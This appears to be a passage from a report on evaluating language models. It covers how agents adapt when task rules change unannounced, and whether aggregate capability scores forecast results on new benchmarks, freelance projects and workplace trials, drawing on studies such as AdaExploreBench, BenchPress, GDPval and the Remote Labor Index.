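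The weaker models usually encountered the change but responded badly. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, because they could plan for it from the start.

Singh and colleagues also tested how practice affects these losses. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, either on ordinary tasks only or on a mixture in which half the tasks had altered environments. They then tested it only on tasks that were new to it.

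| Training | Usual environment | Altered environment | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |

Training on ordinary tasks raised the ordinary score and the score after a change in proportion, so the gap between them grew from 29 points to 46. Mixed training gave almost the same ordinary score but a much higher score after a change. Two models with equal ordinary scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle a change, depending on how they were trained. Ackerman's theory suggests a similar effect in people, who should find it harder to stop a response they have practised under constant conditions.

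### Rules that change partway through

In both of those studies, the task was already different when the model started it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules while the agent is working, which is closer to the human experiments.

In one scenario the agent schedules work orders in a factory. For each order it sees measurements such as the remaining labour hours and the recent trend in output, then picks one of four actions, which range from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. Three of the measurements determine the best action, but the agent isn't told which. It can invent test cases and see how well each action would do. Partway through, the rules change without warning. A new measurement replaces one of the three, and one of the remaining two starts to have the opposite effect.

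The benchmark is scaled so that random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Before the rules changed, six of the eight models had learned to do clearly better than chance. In the first batch of cases after the change, their scores fell by 26.9 points on average. By the last two batches they had partly recovered, but each was still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below its earlier level.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven of the models with rules that never changed. The scores below are averages over all the cases, so the effect of the rule change on the scores combines the first drop with later recovery.

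| Model | Rules stay the same | Rules change | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.6 | 52.9 | 14.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.5 | 61.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.6 | 37.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.1 | 35.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.8 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.4 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.1 | 0.6 |

Models that scored higher under stable rules tended to lose more when the rules changed (r = .66), though the correlation isn't statistically significant and GPT-6 Sol is a large exception. Lang and Bliese found a similar pattern in people, with abler people losing more when a task changes. The simplest explanation for both findings is that someone who never learned the old rules, or a model that never did, has no performance to lose. Sol tried 99 different test cases per episode when the rules changed and 57 when they didn't, so extra exploration may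 have helped it recover. But when the researchers forced models to try more cases, their scores did not improve on average.

Models were better at identifying that a new measurement mattered than that an old one had reversed its effect, correctly reporting 34% of the replacements and 11% of the reversals. In one factory episode, Sol tried two cases that differed only in the output trend, whose effect had just reversed, but still reported the old direction at the end. In 36% of all episodes, models described exactly the same rules after the change as before it.

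The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the benchmark removes past cases and the model's choices from its input, leaving only the results and its own test cases. When the researchers left everything visible, scores rose by 10 points on average. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that new layouts or characters can also slow agents' learning of a game, even when its rules stay the same.

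### What a growth-curve study of models would measure

No published study appears to have fitted the discontinuous growth model to a large sample of language models. Wang and colleagues have most of what such a study needs: repeated scores before and after an unannounced change, and a comparison without the change. A full study would estimate each language model's immediate loss and later recovery separately, and test whether an aggregate capability score predicts either.

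The capability score should come from other benchmarks. The correlations above use a model's score on the original tasks both to measure its ability and to calculate how far its score fell after the change. A model that was lucky on the original tasks will therefore seem both more able and more affected by the change. With 60 models, a correlation of about .25 would be statistically significant, but if some models were closely related, the effective sample would be smaller and the correlation would need to be larger.

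Researchers could also compare exact copies of each model, some that had practised under the old rules and some that started fresh under the new ones. This would separate the effect of lost practice from interference by old habits.

Even this design would differ from the human experiments in one way. In a laboratory, researchers give everyone the same practice before the change and observe it. Models have already been trained on years' worth of text and have had an unknown amount of practice at similar tasks, which may differ from one model to another. A small drop in performance could mean that a model adapts well, or that its developers had already trained it on tasks with altered conditions. Singh and colleagues' training experiment shows how large the effect of such training can be, and now that these tests are public, developers can train models for them.

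## Do general capability scores forecast how models do on untried tasks and real work?

A language model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others to within about five percentage points, as long as other models have already been tested on the benchmarks being predicted. Predictions are less accurate when no model has been tested on a benchmark, and even good ones often miss which model will fail at which task. There is less evidence about paid work. Newer models complete more freelance projects than older ones, but a model can do well at one kind of work and fail almost completely at another. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in one collection and on 2.5% of the projects in another.

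These results bear on condition 6, which requires the new work to resemble the work already studied. Psychologists can forecast success in an unstudied job using validity generalization, which draws on many studies of other jobs. AI research has no comparable collection of studies linking general scores to later performance at work. Most of the evidence comes from hiding part of a table of results and predicting the hidden part from the rest.

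### What a validation study needs

If a researcher wants to know whether an aggregate capability score predicts how well models process insurance claims, she has to choose the benchmarks and the formula for combining them before she sees any claims results. Otherwise, she could pick whichever benchmarks happen to agree with those results. She also has to keep the claims tasks, and any benchmark built from similar claims, out of the score, because otherwise it would partly measure the outcome it is meant to predict.

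She also needs many models. If the score correlates .80 with claims performance across ten unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval runs from .34 to .95. With forty models, it runs from .65 to .89. Several should be close competitors, because firms choose between models like those.

Researchers should then compare the score with simpler predictors, such as a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Suppose the score correlates .80 with claims performance, the release date correlates .75 with it, and the two predictors correlate .90 with each other. The score alone explains 64% of the differences in performance between models, and the date alone explains 56%. Together they explain 64.5%, so the score adds only about 8 percentage points to what the date already explains. A firm that always chose the newest model would do nearly as well as one that chose by benchmark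 score.

The researcher should also report the size of the errors, because a correlation wouldn't reveal that every forecast was 30 points too high.

None of the studies below does all of this with real work as the outcome, though several do parts of it well.

### Model level, task difficulty and interaction

A model's result on a task can be split up like this:

result = overall average + model level + task difficulty + model-by-task interaction + noise

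The model level is how far the model's average score is above or below the average for all models, and the task difficulty is how far the average score on the task is above or below the average for all tasks. Adding both to the overall average gives the forecast for a model with no special strengths or weaknesses. The actual result can differ from this forecast because of the model-by-task interaction, which would appear again if the researcher repeated the test, and noise, which would change.

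In this invented example, three models try three kinds of work, and the overall average is 60%. Each cell shows the result forecast from the model's level and the task's difficulty, followed by the actual result, with noise left out.

| | Contracts (+20) | Spreadsheets (0) | Video (−20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (+15) | 95 → 87 | 75 → 73 | 55 → 65 |
| Model B (0) | 80 → 88 | 60 → 64 | 40 → 28 |
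| Model C (−15) | 65 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 25 → 27 |

Across the nine model-task pairs, the forecasts correlate .95 with the results and are off by 5.3 points on average. Yet a firm that used them to choose a model for contracts would pick A over B, expecting a 15-point lead, but B is slightly better. For video, the forecast lead of B over C is also 15 points, but the actual lead is one point.

The correlation is high mostly because it reflects large differences. Contracts are easier than video for every model, and A is much stronger than C. Model level and task difficulty account for 90% of the variance in the table, and their interaction accounts for the other 10%. But knowing that another job is easier doesn't help a firm fill the one it has. Without task difficulty, the interaction makes up 23% of the remaining variance, and its share would be larger among models of nearly equal level.

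In real data, researchers can't separate interaction from noise with a single run. If B fails at video once, it may be bad at video or it may have failed by chance. To find out which, they have to run each model several times on each task, or on many similar tasks.

### Forecasting results in a new language

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated 100 templates for primary-school arithmetic problems into 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The mathematics is the same in every language, so differences in models' scores between languages don't come from harder problems.

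The researchers left out one language at a time and forecast each AI model's score in it from the model's size, whether the model reasoned at length before answering, how much web text exists in the language, and how far the language's grammar differs from English. They also estimated each model's overall strength from its results in the other languages.

Across 768 pairs of model and language, the forecasts correlated .96 with the actual scores and were off by 5.98 points on average. Using averages instead would have given an error of about 9.8 points, judging from the reported 39% improvement. Forecasts of a language's average difficulty were off by only 3.2 points.

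The features of the languages accounted for 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variance. The researchers could therefore explain why models in general do worse in Marathi than in English, but mostly not why a particular model does unexpectedly badly in a particular language. For example, Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, scored 23% in English when its size and the features of English implied 75%. Several large models also scored well below their forecasts in Estonian.

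When Enevoldsen and colleagues added each model's results on just ten templates in the new language, the average prediction error fell from 5.98 to 4.19 points. Those results captured some of the model-by-language interaction, which general descriptions of the model and the language had missed.

This is a mild test of condition 6 because only the language was new. A firm that moves a model from arithmetic to insurance claims changes much more than the language.

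### Forecasting a benchmark the model hasn't taken

*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to forecast across different subjects. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from a model's size. As Kearns describes it, this method instead reduces a model's benchmark scores to a few capability numbers by principal component analysis, then uses a curve to relate those numbers to performance on a new task. Kearns argues that the main capability number is still largely a stand-in for size, and that the method fits the known benchmarks too closely. An alternative that separated size from capability and allowed for measurement error predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately.

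Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use newer models and messier data. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but had scores for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, adds up an overall level, a model's offset and a benchmark's offset, as in the invented example, then estimates part of the interaction from two further factors. For example, if models that are relatively good at long documents also tend to be relatively good at programming, the method can use one strength to forecast the other.

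When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 points. BenchPress also put models in the right order on a benchmark 92% of the time if their true scores differed by at least five points. Over all pairs of models, including near-ties, it was right 84% of the time. These figures imply that it was right in only about 56% of the pairs less than five points apart, not much better than a coin toss. (The estimate is rough, because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.)

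In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos forecast scores for 27 models, using only a few of each model's own scores and data from models released before it.

| Scores known for the new model | Reported median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the calculation counts the known scores as forecasts with zero error. If ten of a model's 30 published scores are known, the ten zeros pull the median down so far that about three quarters of the actual forecasts have errors larger than the reported figure. The earlier test counts only hidden scores, so its figure of 4.6 points is a better guide to the accuracy of a real forecast.

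One result supports the idea of a general capability. When the researchers removed all the other benchmarks in the target benchmark's category, forecasts of its scores did not get detectably worse. Scores on a mathematics test, for example, could be forecast about as well without other mathematics tests. Forecasts did get worse when the researchers removed the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their category. As in the factor studies, a test's subject was a poor guide to which other tests would predict its scores.

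But every benchmark in the table already had scores from at least eight models, and forecasts were better for benchmarks that more models had taken. Those scores give the method a rough estimate of a benchmark's difficulty before it makes a forecast. This is like predicting how a beginner will do in a job that others have already done. The method would have no estimate of difficulty for a task that no model had tried.

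### Demand profiles

A forecaster can estimate the difficulty of an untried task by examining what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating a question's demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, and these ratings make up the question's demand profile.

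A model's abilities are measured on the same scales as a question's demands. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model easily meets three of the demands but falls well short of the second, so it will probably fail. An average score would not show this mismatch.

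The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models. For each model, they trained a simple program to forecast from a question's demand profile whether the model would answer it correctly. They tested each program on three sets of questions, drawn from tasks it had trained on, tasks it had never seen, and whole benchmarks it had never seen.

The table shows how often the program's forecasts gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, averaged over the models with more weight for the accurate ones. It also shows the typical gap between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate.

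| Questions | Right question ranked higher | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

A model's average accuracy would score 50% on the first measure, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The demand profiles scored much higher, even on unfamiliar benchmarks, where they also held up better than two programs that made predictions from the text of the questions. One of these, a fine-tuned language model, matched the demand profiles on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on unfamiliar ones.

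The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, the kind that now leads most rankings. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the range of demands their questions covered and too few very hard questions, and they expect better coverage to fix much of the problem. That fix is plausible but untested. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is far behind current models, and answering a question is much simpler than carrying out a project over several hours. On a long project, an agent can also recover from a mistake, or a single mistake can make the whole result worthless. A profile of separate demands doesn't account for either possibility.

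Demand profiles are still the most promising approach for work that is new to everyone, because they don't require anyone to have tried the task. Job analysts make similar judgments about human work when they rate a job's complexity. Both methods depend on the rater seeing in advance what will make the work hard.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Benchmark questions are a convenient outcome to forecast, but employers care about work. Two collections come closer to it.

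OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers. Experts wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and compiling a report on an insurance claim (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

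*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done, most of them found through the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The share of projects an agent passes is called the automation rate.

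| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by experts | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.2, as of February 2026 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best system, as of February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

GPT-5.2 had the same general capability in both tests, so no single score for the model could have forecast both results. A forecaster would also have needed to know how hard each kind of work was for models. The gap between the results partly reflects the tools the model had. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the Remote Labor Index worked without programs such as Photoshop, and early runs had a one-hour time limit.

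Models' rankings were more consistent across tests than their scores. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 led both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It also did substantially better than GPT-5.2 on an independent version of GDPval. These results fit the benchmark forecasts, where it was easier to tell which model was stronger than to predict success in new conditions. However, this is only one comparison among a few leading models.

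### The newest results on freelance projects

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to about 16%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates, which correspond to the following numbers of projects out of 240:

| System | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
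| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference too small to matter here.

The three newest of the eight models have the three highest rates. If release date were unrelated to the results, this would happen once in 56 times, since there are 56 ways to choose three models from eight. An aggregate score that put the same three models on top would therefore have predicted nothing that the release dates didn't. To improve on release dates, the score would have to predict differences within the older or newer group, but the results there are too imprecise to test this well. For example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

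The newest models were also tested in a better setup. Each ran in its developer's own coding tool, could operate a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup, and the published rates don't show how much each contributed.

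In the Remote Labor Index, models' success on freelance projects did not fall as human completion time rose. This counts against a common way to estimate task difficulty, METR's time-horizon measure, which assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks would poorly predict which of these projects a model can complete.

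### How reliable are the judges?

An outcome that judges can't measure well is hard to forecast. According to Scale Labs, which helps run the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators vote on each project and their agreement is 94.4%. But because nearly every project fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree on 95% of them. A better test would be how often evaluators agree about the projects that at least one of them passed.

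Automated judges are much cheaper, and they repeat the pattern of a good ranking with a poor estimate of the level. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge the projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched the human one on four older systems. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

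The judge's ranking of the models correlated .90 with the human ranking, but the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. One reason is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

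Even a test with clear rules may not rank the newest models reliably enough for the ranking to be worth forecasting. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks with outcomes that can be checked. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them and the sixth passes 41%, a difference of six tasks. If a model's result on each task were an independent draw, chance could easily produce a difference that size. A general score that fails to predict this ranking is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

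### Trying the model on the job

An employer usually can't have fifty applicants each do a month of work before hiring one, but it can test AI models in roughly this way. For example, a firm can give several models the same fifty past claims in an afternoon and compare the results with what its own staff decided. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, has proposed that firms give AI models job interviews of this kind and rely less on published benchmarks.

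The trial is equivalent to a work sample test in human hiring. Human beginners can't take such a test because they don't yet know how to do the work, but a model may already know enough to attempt it, and the firm can put its handbook in the input.

A trial measures the model-by-task interaction directly, along with the difficulty of the firm's own work. How many tasks does it take? Suppose a forecast from general scores has a standard error of 10 points, and the model's true success rate is about 80%. The standard error of a trial with n tasks is

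√(.80 × .20 ÷ n)

With 16 tasks, the trial's typical error is also 10 points, so it is about as accurate as the general forecast. With 50 tasks, the error falls to 5.7 points, and combining the trial with the forecast reduces it to 4.9. The trial should then count for about three quarters of the combined estimate.

Fifty tasks may be too few to rank two models that perform similarly. If one model would succeed at 80% of claims in the long run and another at 70%, testing each on a separate set of 50 claims would rank them in the wrong order about one time in eight. Giving both models the same claims usually helps, because neither can then get an easier set.

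Computing costs are modest even for long projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, so a trial of 20 projects would cost at most $1,000 for most models and $3,000 for Fable 5. Expert judging may well cost more. A firm could save money by using an automated judge to shortlist models and people to judge the finalists, since the automated judge ranked models well but overstated their success.

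A trial on past cases is also easier than the job, because someone has already collected the relevant files, cleared up any confusion and settled what the client wanted. Brand and Burnham make a similar criticism of the published work tests, in which a model gets one set of instructions and produces one result. An employee would ask questions, work around missing documents and deal with colleagues who change their minds. A fairer trial would run the model alongside staff on live cases for several weeks, recording its decisions without acting on them.

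Even a trial on live cases would include few rare ones. If one claim in 500 involves a serious fraud, a trial of 50 claims has a 90% chance of containing none. The firm would have to add such claims deliberately, and it can do that only for problems it has already seen or can imagine.

A trial is also impossible when the work doesn't exist yet. A government that wants to know how next year's models will do in jobs nobody has created has no past cases to test them on and no staff decisions to compare them with. It has to rely on general scores and on judgments about what the new work will require, and the evidence for forecasts is weakest in this situation.
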